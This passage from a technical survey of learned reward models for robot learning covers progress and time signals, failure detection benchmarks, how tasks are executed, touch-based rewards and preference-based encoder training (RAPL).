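Liu and colleagues compared VIP with their own model, TimeRewarder, on runs that fail. TimeRewarder takes two frames, $u$ and $v$, from a successful video of length $T$ and learns to predict the signed time between them,

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1},$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Half-finished or failed runs never appear in the training videos. The frame pairs come in both orders, however, so the network sees many examples in which the task appears to go backwards and learns to give them negative values. The robot's reward at each step is the predicted time between its last image and its current one. Training uses pairs of nearby frames more often than distant ones, because the reward compares neighbours.

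The TimeRewarder paper plots the scores for one successful and one failed run in each of two simulated tasks. In one task, the robot had to open a window, and in the failed run it made the opening movement without touching the handle. VIP's score was misleading because the movement looked right, while TimeRewarder's rose only when the robot made contact with the window. In the other failed run, the robot grasped a basketball but never lifted it. VIP gave no credit for the grasp. A third model, PROGRESSOR, which estimates where a frame lies between a start image and a goal image, gave the run a nearly maximum score once the robot had the ball.

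In a plot of the embeddings for the window task, VIP's embeddings also failed to separate the successful run from the failed one. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the goal image, because the distance to it carries little information when the current scene is far from the one it shows. The comparison covers only four runs, and its version of VIP used a different network and learned from 100 simulated demonstrations of the task, so it is not the model that Ma and colleagues trained on everyday video. Still, the window example matches what happened on Verghese and Atkeson's real robot, where VIP kept rewarding a gripper that had missed the microwave's handle.

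In a much broader set of reinforcement-learning experiments, Liu and colleagues trained robots on ten tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark. They used 100 demonstration videos per task, eight random seeds and 200,000 practice steps per robot. TimeRewarder gave the highest success rate and the fastest learning on nine of the ten tasks, ahead of VIP, PROGRESSOR and several methods that compare the robot's run directly with the demonstrations. It also beat the simulator's hand-written dense reward on nine tasks. That reward often gives little guidance before the robot touches the object.

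So a reward that comes entirely from time can teach a robot very well. Two details of the experiment help explain this. First, all the methods in this comparison also received a signal from the simulator when the task was done, which reduces the incentive to collect the learned reward without finishing. Second, training included backward pairs. Without them, success dropped sharply on the basketball task and on one where the robot pushes with a stick. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and the model trained without backward pairs rewarded them as partial successes.

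On three tasks, Liu and colleagues trained TimeRewarder on 20 videos of people plus a single simulated demonstration. Robots learned much better when it was trained on both sources than on either alone.

### Testing on mistakes and recoveries

Testing whether a model follows progress or time requires recordings in which the two differ, along with a reference for actual progress. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a dataset, ReSTEP, with 3,156 recordings of one robot handling parcels and storing medicine bottles. All end in success, but 263 include a mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong.

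The reference rises steadily through each stage and falls during a marked mistake. If progress had been rising by $\alpha$ per frame and stood at $v$ when a mistake of $L$ frames began, it falls by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $v = 0.4$, a mistake that lasts 20 frames brings the reference down to 0.2. A mistake of 5 frames brings it down to 0.35, even if the robot dropped the object both times. The size of the fall therefore depends on how long the mistake lasted and not on how much work it undid. This is a better reference than the clock, but time is still in it.

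VOC would penalise a model for correctly lowering its score, so they compare the order of a model's scores with the order of this reference. Their model, REMORA, has a memory of earlier frames and predicts a distribution over progress values. If a picture fits two stages of the task, the distribution has two peaks, and REMORA reports the one closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain mistakes, the average error was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same network reported the median instead, the error was 0.060, probably because a median can jump between two peaks or fall between them.

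SARM, an earlier model that recognises the stage first and then estimates progress within it, had an error of 0.035 and put the frames in slightly better order than REMORA did (0.978 against 0.959). Wang and colleagues trained both models on the same references. They did not test VIP or a model that only counts time. A model that only counts time might score reasonably well on this test, because mistakes take up only about 2% of the frames in the bottle recordings.

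### Twenty-seven models and 1,702 falls

Liang and colleagues' November 2026 comparison did include a clock. They took 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, with unstaged failures, and had people mark when each part of a task was achieved or lost. Sampling the videos once a second gave 17,381 steps at which the state of the task changed, and 1,702 of these (9.8%) were losses of progress.

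They sort reward models into families by what their outputs represent. The table gives each family's range of results on single-camera video. The ranking score is Kendall's tau, which measures how well a model orders finished attempts at one task. The last column is the F1 score for detecting falls, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Family | Question | Models | VOC | Ranking | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
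| Outcome | Did the task succeed? | RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | ProcVLM, SOLE-R1, *TOPReward*, GVL | 0.38–0.79 | 0.08–0.27 | 0.18–0.24 |
| Relative | Which state is better? | Robo-Dopamine (four versions) | 0.32–0.61 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.20–0.24 |
| Temporal value | How much time is left? | RynnValue (two sizes) | 0.46–0.52 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid | Several of these | Robometer, PRIMO-R1, VLAC (two sizes), VLAC-Cut, LRM, Flora-Rewarder | 0.20–0.92 | 0.09–0.57 | 0.14–0.27 |
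| General vision-language models, whole video | How complete is the task? | Seven from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 0.81–0.93 | 0.33–0.70 | 0.12–0.37 |
| Clock | None | Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The clock has the best VOC in the table but never detects a fall. RoboReward has one of the highest VOCs among the models built for robots but the lowest F1 on falls. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

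The F1 scores are low. Calling every step a fall would give an F1 of 0.18, and several of the specialised models score below that. Their progress estimates fluctuate, and the median specialised model predicts a fall at a quarter of the steps where the task is advancing. The general models tend to miss falls when they receive the whole video. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of them, was right about 74% of the falls it reported, but it reported only 24% of the falls that happened.

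The family matters less than one might expect. RynnValue, which learns to predict the time left, detects falls about as well as Robo-Dopamine, which learns to compare the states before and after an action. Methods within the hybrid family differ more than most families differ from each other.

In one run, a robot putting books on a shelf knocked the whole shelf over after 19.6 seconds, which reduced its true progress to zero. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' progress estimates for this run, and five dropped to 0.05 or below. The estimates from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut ended higher than they had been before the shelf fell, and Flora-Rewarder's stayed near 0.5. All three models have a higher VOC than the smallest Robo-Dopamine model, whose estimate did drop.

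The analysis also covered 131 runs in which the task went backwards at some point or was never completed. For 17 of the 27 models, the scores correlated more closely with time than with the state of the task in most of these runs. This happened in 75% of the runs for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The gaps between the two correlations were usually small, however, so the models are mixing the two signals rather than tracking time alone.

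The test is harsher than it looks in one respect, because the reference gives a robot temporary credit during an attempt and removes it if the attempt fails. These removals make up 863 of the 1,702 falls. A model that gave no credit for a grasp until the object was in the hand would show no change there, and the test would count that as a miss. Drops and failed releases account for another 704 falls, and missing these is harder to justify. Only 66 falls, from seven runs, came from the loss of something the robot had already achieved, as with the shelf.

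A model can miss most falls and still be useful for choosing good recordings after the fact, which only requires the final scores to be in the right order. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts with the highest final Robometer scores, all were complete successes, compared with 47% of attempts picked at random. For RoboReward, the figure was 93%. Rewarding a robot at every step also requires the score to go down at the right moment, because a robot that practises against the reward will learn to exploit any failure to do so.

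### Teaching a reward that progress can fall

TimeRewarder trains its network on successful videos played in reverse to teach it what setbacks look like. This requires no new footage, but a real setback doesn't look like a reversed success. A dropped cup falls and rolls, whereas a reversed lift shows a hand carefully lowering the cup to the table.

PROGRESSOR continues to train while the robot practises and lowers its scores for the robot's attempts, on the assumption that a beginner's frames are worse than they look. This requires no labels and reduces scores that the robot might otherwise exploit. It also reduces scores for attempts that are going well, so training on the expert videos has to raise those scores again. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, robots trained with PROGRESSOR did worse than those trained with TimeRewarder on at least nine of the ten tasks, and had similar trouble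 with failed grasps.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses real setbacks, starting from roughly 100,000 recordings of real robots and labelling where progress stalled, where it fell, and where the robot recovered. If a robot dropped a cup, an annotator only had to judge that the state after the drop was worse than the states before it and after the recovery, without giving any state a numerical value. A language model and a person labelled the recordings separately. On one set of 8,146 recordings, they chose the same main category 87.56% of the time, and a third party reviewed the disagreements.

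Successful recordings without such events still get time labels, which fix the scale. For a setback with a recovery, the loss at a frame $t$ during the setback is

$$\ell(t) = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)^2,$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted progress at that frame, $p_a$ the prediction just before the setback, $p_r$ the prediction after the recovery, and $m$ a margin. Suppose a model has learned the time labels of the cup run, so that it predicts 0.4 for frame 4, 0.5 for frame 5 and 0.8 for frame 8. With a margin of 0.1, the loss for frame 5 is $(0.5 - 0.4 + 0.1)^2 = 0.04$. It reaches zero when the prediction for frame 5 has come down to 0.3. The loss leaves the predictions for frames 4 and 8 where they are.

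The robot's reward is a signal for finishing the task plus the shaping term $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaping term for dropping the cup was $0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.4 = 0.095$ under the old predictions, and it is $-0.103$ under the corrected ones.

Across 40 simulated tasks, robots trained with Event2Reward succeeded 18.16 percentage points more often than robots rewarded only for finishing. Nie and colleagues allowed real robot arms 30 minutes of training per task. The figures are average success rates in percent.

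| Tasks | Signal for finishing only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertions | 23.3 | 37.8 | 60.0 |
| Three object-handling tasks | 66.7 | 81.7 | 90.0 |

Part of the advantage over Robometer may come from a newer underlying vision-language model. A separate simulated experiment used the same underlying model for all versions. In that experiment, training on time labels and marked setbacks together worked better than training on either alone. It also worked better than combining time labels with judgements about which of two whole attempts was better, the kind of comparison Robometer uses. Those judgements don't show when the worse attempt went wrong.

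Training on labelled setbacks doesn't guarantee that a model will detect them, though. VLAC-Cut also learned from recordings with marked failures and recoveries, and its F1 on falls was only 0.27, the best of any specialised model in Liang and colleagues' single-camera results. It detected 15% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had already achieved. On 34 failed attempts that looked much like successes, it gave half of them a final score as high as that of a typical completed attempt. The 27 models tested did not include Event2Reward, TimeRewarder, PROGRESSOR or VIP, so their performance on the same falls has not been measured directly.

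## Tasks where it matters how the work is done

Suppose a robot has to move a bag of potato chips from a table to a shelf. In one run it holds the bag gently, and in another it crushes the chips. The bag rises smoothly to the same place both times, so a reward that tracked progress perfectly would score the two runs the same. They differ only in the *manner of execution*, meaning the robot's path, grip, force and speed, and the order of its steps.

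### A bag of chips, lifted four ways

The numbers below are invented. Each row lists the distance between the robot's embedding and the goal embedding, from the first frame to the last. The gentle and crushing runs have identical distances because the encoder ignores the hand and the broken chips are hidden inside the bag. In the third run, the robot lifts the bag just as gently but more slowly. In the last run, the squeeze dents the bag enough to change the embedding. The sums of these distances start at the second frame.

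| Run | Distances to the goal | Total of progress differences | Total of goal-distance rewards | Progress differences, discounted by 0.98 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle grip | 10, 6, 3, 0 | 10 | −9 | 9.82 |
| Crushing grip | 10, 6, 3, 0 | 10 | −9 | 9.82 |
| Slow, careful lift | 10, 8, 6, 3, 0 | 10 | −17 | 9.66 |
| Crushing grip, bag visibly dented | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 10 | −13 | 9.74 |

If the gentle and crushing runs have the same embeddings at every step, any reward computed from those embeddings will be the same for both, even if a large network computes it from the whole sequence. The robot will settle on whichever grip is easier to learn, which is probably the crushing one because a tight grip drops fewer bags.

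The progress-difference reward has a further problem. Without discounting, its total depends only on the two ends of the run, as it did for VIP's planner:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - d_T.$$

All four runs start at a distance of 10 from the goal and end at 0, so they all earn 10. Even when the encoder registers the dented bag, the reward lost during the squeeze comes back by the time the bag reaches the shelf. Only damage that still shows in the last frame lowers the total. If the bag ended up crumpled, at a distance of 1, the run would earn 9.

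A goal-distance reward adds up over the whole run, but every extra step lowers the total. The slow, careful lift therefore gets the lowest total in the table, −17, which is worse than the run that visibly crushes the bag.

Discounting brings some of this preference for speed into the progress-difference reward. The split that Ma and colleagues use for VIP's reward gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t(d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - \gamma^T d_T - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t d_{t+1}.$$

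With $\gamma = 0.98$, the last term is 2% of the discounted goal distances. That puts the careful lift last again by a small margin, and the gentle and crushing grips are still tied.

Some aspects of how a task is done don't show in a single image. A photograph of a gripper holding a full tin looks much the same whether it squeezes with 5 newtons or 50, and a gripper in mid-swing can look like one at rest. A reward can detect speed by comparing several frames, as the multi-frame embeddings of Dwibedi and colleagues do. Force is visible only through its effects, such as a dent or a slip, and the fingers often hide those from the camera.

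### What each training rule encourages an encoder to keep

An encoder might still represent a good deal about manner if its training gives it a use for the information.

| Training rule | Information that lowers the loss | Information that the loss does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Two-camera time contrast (time-contrastive networks) | Whatever both cameras show and whatever changes between moments, including the pose of the hand | Force that leaves no visible trace |
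| Alignment across bodies (XIRL) | The stages that all the bodies go through | Finger positions, grip, and the path within a stage |
| Time to the goal (VIP) | Whatever helps predict how many steps remain | Differences in manner that don't affect the time left |

The two-camera rule is the most likely to capture how a task is done, because a small change, such as a hand closing a little further, is visible in both phones' videos. Aligning videos across different bodies makes this kind of detail harder to keep.

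VIP's rule could even penalise careful handling. People usually slow down when they handle fragile objects, so a frame with a careful grip tends to be more steps from the end than a frame with a hurried grip at the same stage. If the two grips look different, the loss encourages the encoder to put the careful one farther from the goal. This follows from the loss, but I know of no experiment that tests it.

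All three rules also do little to make the encoder learn a condition that every demonstrator always respects. Suppose the training videos show people carrying full cups across a room. The cup is upright in every frame, so its tilt doesn't help distinguish one moment from another, match a frame to its counterpart in another video, or predict the time left. The encoder may still represent tilt, perhaps because it began as a network trained on photographs, but nothing in the loss requires it. In pouring videos the tilt changes, so the same rules do encourage the encoder to represent it.

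Video-language reward models depend on their labels in a similar way. Liang and colleagues point out that a model learns stages and their order from time labels, and learns from outcome labels to tell finished endings from failed ones. It has to learn any distinction the labels don't mark from pretraining or other data.

A reward that follows a demonstration step by step can teach a robot some of how the task is done, because the robot loses reward when it strays from the person's path. The time-contrastive pouring reward did this for whatever features its encoder represented, and Lum and colleagues' robot learned to tip the plate from this kind of reward. But such rewards also lead the robot to copy things that don't matter, such as the person's timing.

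### Accident or requirement

Successful videos alone are not enough to determine which parts of a person's behavior a robot must copy. A person may scoop up five pens at once because a human hand can, but a gripper should be free to move them differently. The gripper should still keep a full cup upright, because the task requires it.

One rule could count a run as a success if the cup ends on the shelf, and another could also require the cup to stay upright. If nobody in the videos tilts a cup, every video satisfies both rules, and more footage of the same kind won't show which one is right. Likewise, if every demonstrator scoops, the videos can't distinguish a rule that requires scooping from one that checks only the result.

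Varied successful demonstrations can show that a particular way of doing a task isn't required. If someone moves the pens one by one and the video still counts as a success, scooping can't be required. XIRL provides this kind of evidence because its demonstrations come from different bodies. But successes alone can't confirm a requirement, because that takes runs that break it and that someone has marked as bad. A few careless videos labeled as successes would also make a real requirement look optional.

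Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that with only positive examples it is extremely hard to calibrate how often a reward model approves something it shouldn't, because those errors concern outcomes the model has never seen. They are responding to researchers who hope that a reward model could learn to recognise when it is unsure without any recordings of bad behaviour.

The same movement can also be right in one scene and wrong in another. *MotIF* (Hwang, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moving a cup near a laptop. The shortest path is best if the cup is empty, but if it holds water, the robot should go around the laptop. A reward that always favored the detour, or ignored the path, would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

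### Writing the requirements down

The direct solution is for a person to specify which aspects of how the task is done matter. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks in which general-purpose AI models control robots through software tools. A program checks each attempt against the simulator's record. For reverse parking, it checks the direction in which the car entered, whether it crossed a boundary, and where it stopped. A correct final position does not make up for a violation on the way. A robot playing a repeated piano note has to release the key before pressing it again. In a hovering task, a drone has to keep its load within every stability limit for at least the last two seconds, and the count restarts if it breaks one.

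The checks don't cover every part of how a task is done. For example, a robot that must build a tower in a given order from bottom to top doesn't necessarily have to pick up the blocks in a prescribed order. Someone had to decide which parts to check for each task, and that can't be determined from videos of successful attempts.

GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 16 of 84. Many of these tasks have no condition on the path, so this score doesn't measure how well AI models respect such conditions. RobotWorld tests the models that control the robots, not reward models, and its checks use simulator data that a camera-based reward wouldn't have.

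Other benchmarks show how often a robot can succeed and still do the work badly. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on how the robot works to existing simulated tasks, without changing their success criteria. The limits include 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for an object being carried, 5 mm of movement for objects the robot should leave alone, and 2 cm of slip in the grip.

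Fifteen of the robot policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on the tabletop tasks, but each broke a safety limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. A policy can also succeed more often than another but be less safe. On the tabletop tasks, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the limits in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. A reward based only on the final state would have given full reward to all the unsafe successes.

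Fan and colleagues also had to decide where each limit applies. Putting a bottle into a wine rack requires tilting it, so they drop the tilt limit for that action. When a task combines several actions and one of them requires tilting, they drop the limit for the whole run. This avoids false alarms but can miss a spill during the other actions.

People also have to judge how much force is too much, even with exact force readings and a published standard. *SPECOLA* (2026), which describes a tool for writing such rules, bases a contact limit of 140 newtons on the safety standard ISO/TS 15066 and applies it to a simulated task of turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. One policy succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and another in all 50, but 42 and 47 of those successes, respectively, went over the limit, each time while a finger pressed the stove's button. The revised rule allows a short, firm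 press, as long as the force stays below 280 newtons and, if it rises above 140, returns below it within half a second. Fan and colleagues base their limit of 200 newtons on the same standard.

A brief spike in force can break something without raising the average much. *Tabero* (2026) therefore reports both the average force and the mean of the highest 5% of readings, separately for the robot's grip and for the force it applies.

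In care work, too, a method can complete a task without doing it safely. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), a largely scripted method completed the most tasks (72.9%) but also produced some very high contact forces. When runs also had to pass a safety gate, its score fell to between 35.0% and 72.1%, depending on where the gate was set.

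Records of this kind can be used to improve a robot as well as evaluate it. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train a policy to prefer safe runs to unsafe ones, and the share of safe runs on one group of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%.

### Judging a run by its whole motion

Simulator checks need exact forces and positions. Hwang and colleagues instead wanted to judge how a task is done from ordinary camera images and a sentence stating the requirement. They used 653 recordings of people and 369 of a robot, across 13 task categories such as stirring, brushing hair and delivering a drink. Each task has two to five distinct motions, and people wrote a description of each motion, such as moving down while making side-to-side strokes.

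Their model, MotIF, receives only one image per run: the last frame, with the path of a single point on the hand, the gripper or the object drawn over it in colours that change with time. It also receives the task and a description of the motion, and outputs whether the image matches them. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on all the human recordings and 100 of the robot's, pairing each recording with its correct description and ten wrong ones.

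The test used 134 other robot recordings, some with new camera angles, tasks or surroundings. *Precision* is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right, and *recall* is the share of matching descriptions that the model accepted. A model that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 0.09.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4V | 0.25 | 0.54 |
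| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| MotIF's training, last frame without the path | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MotIF | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Surprisingly, the model in the fourth row did nearly as well without ever seeing the path, so most of the advantage over the general models comes from the extra training. Drawing the path raised recall by ten points and lowered precision by two. The test may be easier than it sounds, because the ten wrong descriptions were the ones worded least like the correct one. Many of them probably described a motion that made no sense for the scene, and a model can reject those without knowing the path. Telling a careful detour from a slightly careless one would be harder.

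Training on the human recordings alone gave a recall of only 0.33 on the robot. Training on 100 robot recordings alone gave a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.83, and adding the human recordings raised these to 0.95 and 0.89. The model therefore learned something about how the task is done from the human videos, and this carried over to the robot, but only when the model also trained on some robot data.

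A path drawn on a flat image leaves out depth, grip and force, so MotIF would accept both the gentle and the crushing lift of the chips. Hwang and colleagues suggest using the model as a reward for reinforcement learning but leave that to future work.

### Reward models and careless runs

Tian and colleagues tested reward models more directly, using recordings of real robots from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot policies in many places. Evaluators score each run from 0 to 100 and explain some of their choices, citing problems such as an unstable grasp or unsafe contact. Tian and colleagues measured how often a reward model ranked two runs of the same task in the same order as the evaluator did. Guessing would give 0.5.

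The three models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL, a method that prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) for a progress score. On picking up and placing objects, they matched human judgments on 72% to 77% of the pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

Tian and colleagues scored each run by summing its rewards over all frames. When the rewards are positive progress scores, this tends to favor longer runs, the reverse of the preference for speed in the chips example. If the paired runs differed in length, the summing could explain some of the disagreement, so I would not attribute the whole decline to the rewards failing to capture how the task was done.

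Their plots of single runs don't have this problem. In one, the lid knocked into the bowl and all three models still gave high rewards, even though the instruction was to lift the lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. In another, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of bad behaviour. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Also showing GVL how the reward should have changed during a failed run gave the largest gains, about 10% even on pouring and tool use. GVL generated these rewards itself, without hand labelling. It produced ten candidate sequences for each pair of runs, and the researchers kept one that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had.

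One objection is that the models lack force and touch data, which a camera doesn't record. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge these runs correctly without such data, so the models could do better with what they have. That is convincing for spills and collisions, which are visible, but not for the chips, because a person watching the video couldn't judge those runs either.

Liang and colleagues found a similar weakness when the robot breaks a condition in the instruction, for example by using the wrong object, leaving one out, or skipping a step that had to come first. On these runs, most of the reward models they tested were worse at telling gains from losses than a rule that always predicts progress. The general vision-language models detected drops much more often than wrong placements, and none of the specialised models detected more than half of the wrong placements. Unlike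 a drop, a neat placement in the wrong box looks like progress to a model that doesn't check the instruction.

Vision-language models in general seem to have difficulty judging the quality of movement. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on videos of people doing fitness exercises, figure skating and diving. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 did only slightly better than chance. Adding skeleton data or using prompts that structured the model's reasoning helped in some cases, but not consistently. Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL.

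### Rewards that use touch or force

The simplest way to limit force is to measure it and subtract a penalty from the reward. In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot had to make contact with a person. When rewarded only for reaching the target, it collected the highest total reward but pressed harder than 50 newtons in 52% of runs. Adding a force term cut this share to 13% without slowing the task. Further terms for jerky movement and abrupt approach cut it to 0.2%, with a median peak force below 10 newtons. The result depended on the weights given to these terms.

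If the penalty for hard contact is too strict, a robot can learn to avoid touching anything. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early attempt with a robot hand, compared an impact penalty alone with versions that added a bonus for surprising outcomes to encourage the hand to explore. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) instead penalizes force only when it exceeds the safe limit by more than 10 newtons, so that the robot doesn't become overly cautious.

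*OmniTacTune* (2026) combines such a penalty with a reward for the object's motion, much like the object-based rewards that follow a tracked path. It rewards the robot for reaching the object (weight 1), grasping it stably according to touch sensors (0.5), and moving it along a generated path (2). The weighted sum is divided by 3.5, so a perfect step earns 1. If the touch sensor deforms too far, the robot loses $1/3.5$, or about 0.29, and the attempt ends, so it also loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. The penalty alone would be weak, because a robot that did everything else perfectly would still earn 0.71 on that step.

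Someone has to choose a threshold for each of these rules. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a reward from touch. Sensors on a gripper's two fingers record how their surfaces deform, and a network turns the sequence of readings into a progress score. The network is trained on the usual targets, which are time labels for successful runs, falling labels when part of a successful run is played backwards, and zero for failures.

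In one simulated gear-assembly run, a reward learned from video rose quickly and levelled off once the gripper reached the object, while the touch reward kept rising until the task was done. When objects moved to new positions, the gap between the video reward's scores for successes and failures shrank from 0.5 to 0.1. The touch reward still separated successes from failures clearly, because contact produces much the same touch signal wherever it happens.

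Adding the touch reward to basic rewards for reaching, lifting and placing raised success at threading a nut from 34% to 56% in simulation. On a real arm that learned from 180 recorded attempts, success at picking up a cube was 97% with the touch reward and 37% with a reward only for finishing. Success at picking up a peg rose by 45 percentage points, but success at inserting it rose by only 10.

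None of this shows that the robot became gentler, because Wu and colleagues divide each sequence of readings by its largest value before passing it to the network. Suppose a gentle grip produces readings of 0, 1, 2 and 2, and a crushing grip 0, 3, 6 and 6. After the division, both are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. A real bag might give way under the stronger grip and change the pattern, but the division still removes the strength itself. They did this so the reward would carry over to new objects, and it did work for a can after training on a box. As with cameras and bodies, ignoring a difference helps the reward transfer but removes information, in this case the amount of force, which gentleness depends on.

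*Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) instead rewards a robot for planning actions and touch signals that are consistent with an expert's. Such a reward can favour a light grip if the expert used one. It can also require the robot to copy accidental details of the expert's grip, as a reward that follows a video does with a person's path.

Touch rewards also lose the main advantage of human video, because ordinary footage of people contains no touch readings. Wu and colleagues learned their real-world reward from 80 attempts, half of them failures, in which a person steered a robot with touch sensors on its fingers. They tested the reward on new positions and a new object but always with the same gripper, so the experiments don't show whether a reward learned from one hand's touch readings would work for another hand.

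## Using human judgements to choose what the reward ignores

A camera can show some of how a robot does a task, such as whether its gripper holds a bag of chips by the edge or by the middle. The reward can depend on this only if the encoder preserves it, and XIRL, R3M and VIP train their encoders without human judgements of what matters. RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning) uses a person's rankings of task videos to train the encoder to place highly ranked videos close to the best one. *What Matters to You?* introduced the method in simulation, and *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to a real robot.

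The more common way to learn from comparisons is to train a network that maps each image directly to a reward, so that the video people preferred gets the higher total. The network must learn from the rankings both which visual features matter and how much reward to give. RAPL uses the rankings only to learn which features matter, and computes the reward with a fixed formula.

### Ranking three videos

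Suppose a person ranks video $i$ first, $j$ second and $k$ third. RAPL takes this to mean that $j$ resembles $i$ more than $k$ does. If $d$ is the distance between two videos under the current encoder, the model gives this ranking the probability

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}},$$

and training adjusts the encoder to make the person's actual rankings as probable as possible. In the simulated experiments, this changes only the last layer of a network that had already learned from ImageNet photographs, about 16,000 numbers. The rankings therefore select and combine features that the network can already compute, which helps explain how a few dozen of them can be enough.

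### Matching two videos by optimal transport

The distance $d$ has to compare whole videos, and RAPL uses optimal transport for this. Each of the $T$ frames in the first video has a weight of $1/T$, which it hands out among the frames of the second video. Each frame of the second video must receive $1/T$ in total. Sending weight between two frames costs more when their embeddings differ more. If $c$ is that difference and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the weight that goes from frame $t$ to frame $t'$, the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan, $\mu^*$:

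$$d = \sum_{t}\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o'_{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

The published formula starts with a minus sign, which would make dissimilar videos count as close, so the version here leaves it out. In practice, RAPL uses a fast approximation that spreads the weight slightly more evenly.

The reward comes from the same plan. The robot's video takes the place of the first video, and a video that the person liked takes the place of the second. Each robot frame earns the negative of its own share of the cost:

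$$r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o'_{t'})\big)\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

Suppose three videos, each three frames long, show a robot carrying a full cup past a laptop. The cup goes round the laptop in videos $i$ and $j$ and over it in $k$. If the encoder outputs only how far the cup has travelled (0, 1, 2), all three videos have the same embeddings. Every distance is then zero, and the ranking that places $i$ closer to $j$ than to $k$ has a probability of 0.5. Now suppose the encoder also outputs a second number, which is 3 when the cup is above the laptop and 0 otherwise. The middle frames of $i$ and $k$ are then 3 apart. With a weight of one third per frame, $d(i,k)$ is 1, and the probability of the ranking rises to 0.73. Training therefore favours the encoder with the second number, and the reward penalises the robot in the frame where the cup is above the laptop.

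Training on the rankings also encourages the encoder to discard features unrelated to them. If the colour of the cup varies between videos regardless of how well they rank, encoding it adds random variation to the distances and makes the rankings harder to predict.

However, no ranking can make RAPL's reward depend on the order of the steps, because optimal transport ignores order under any encoder that processes one frame at a time. Speed is nearly as hard to detect, since a run at half speed has the same mix of frames. Optimal transport does depend on how a run divides its time, and Huey and colleagues, who count RAPL's reward among those that ignore order, found that such matching pushes a robot to spend the same share of its time on each stage as the demonstrator did.

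### A zone to avoid, and objects to keep together

RAPL's first tests used two variations on the X-MAGICAL sweeping task. In *avoid*, the agent must push an object to the goal without entering an off-limits zone. In *group*, it must push two objects to the goal together and not one at a time. A formula stood in for the human judge. For *group*, it was

$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert,$$

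where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the objects' distances to the goal and $p_1$ and $p_2$ their positions. The formula ranked 150 triplets of videos for RAPL. The main rival was XIRL's reward, with an encoder trained on 500 demonstrations.

With RAPL's reward, the agent succeeded about 80% of the time at *avoid* and 60% at *group*, roughly the same as an agent trained on the judge's formula. An agent trained with XIRL's reward did significantly worse. That reward rose whenever the agent made progress through space, even when the run violated the judge's preference. In *group*, it rose when the agent pushed only one object to the goal, because the image then looked more like the finished task.

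A control experiment in *What Matters to You?* supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the grouping condition, so that only delivering the objects counted, XIRL's reward led to about the same final success rate as RAPL's. XIRL's encoder had learned progress well enough, and it did worse only when the way the task was done also mattered. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because RAPL and XIRL also compute the reward differently.

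### Changing only the encoder

The next experiments fixed that problem. A simulated Franka arm had to push objects together to a goal, and five rival encoders used the same optimal-transport reward as RAPL. They included R3M, MVP, which learned from everyday video by filling in hidden parts of images, and a cycle-consistency encoder like XIRL's. A harder version, *clutter*, added four cubes. The arm had to move the two rectangular blocks and leave the cubes alone, and the objects' colours were irrelevant.

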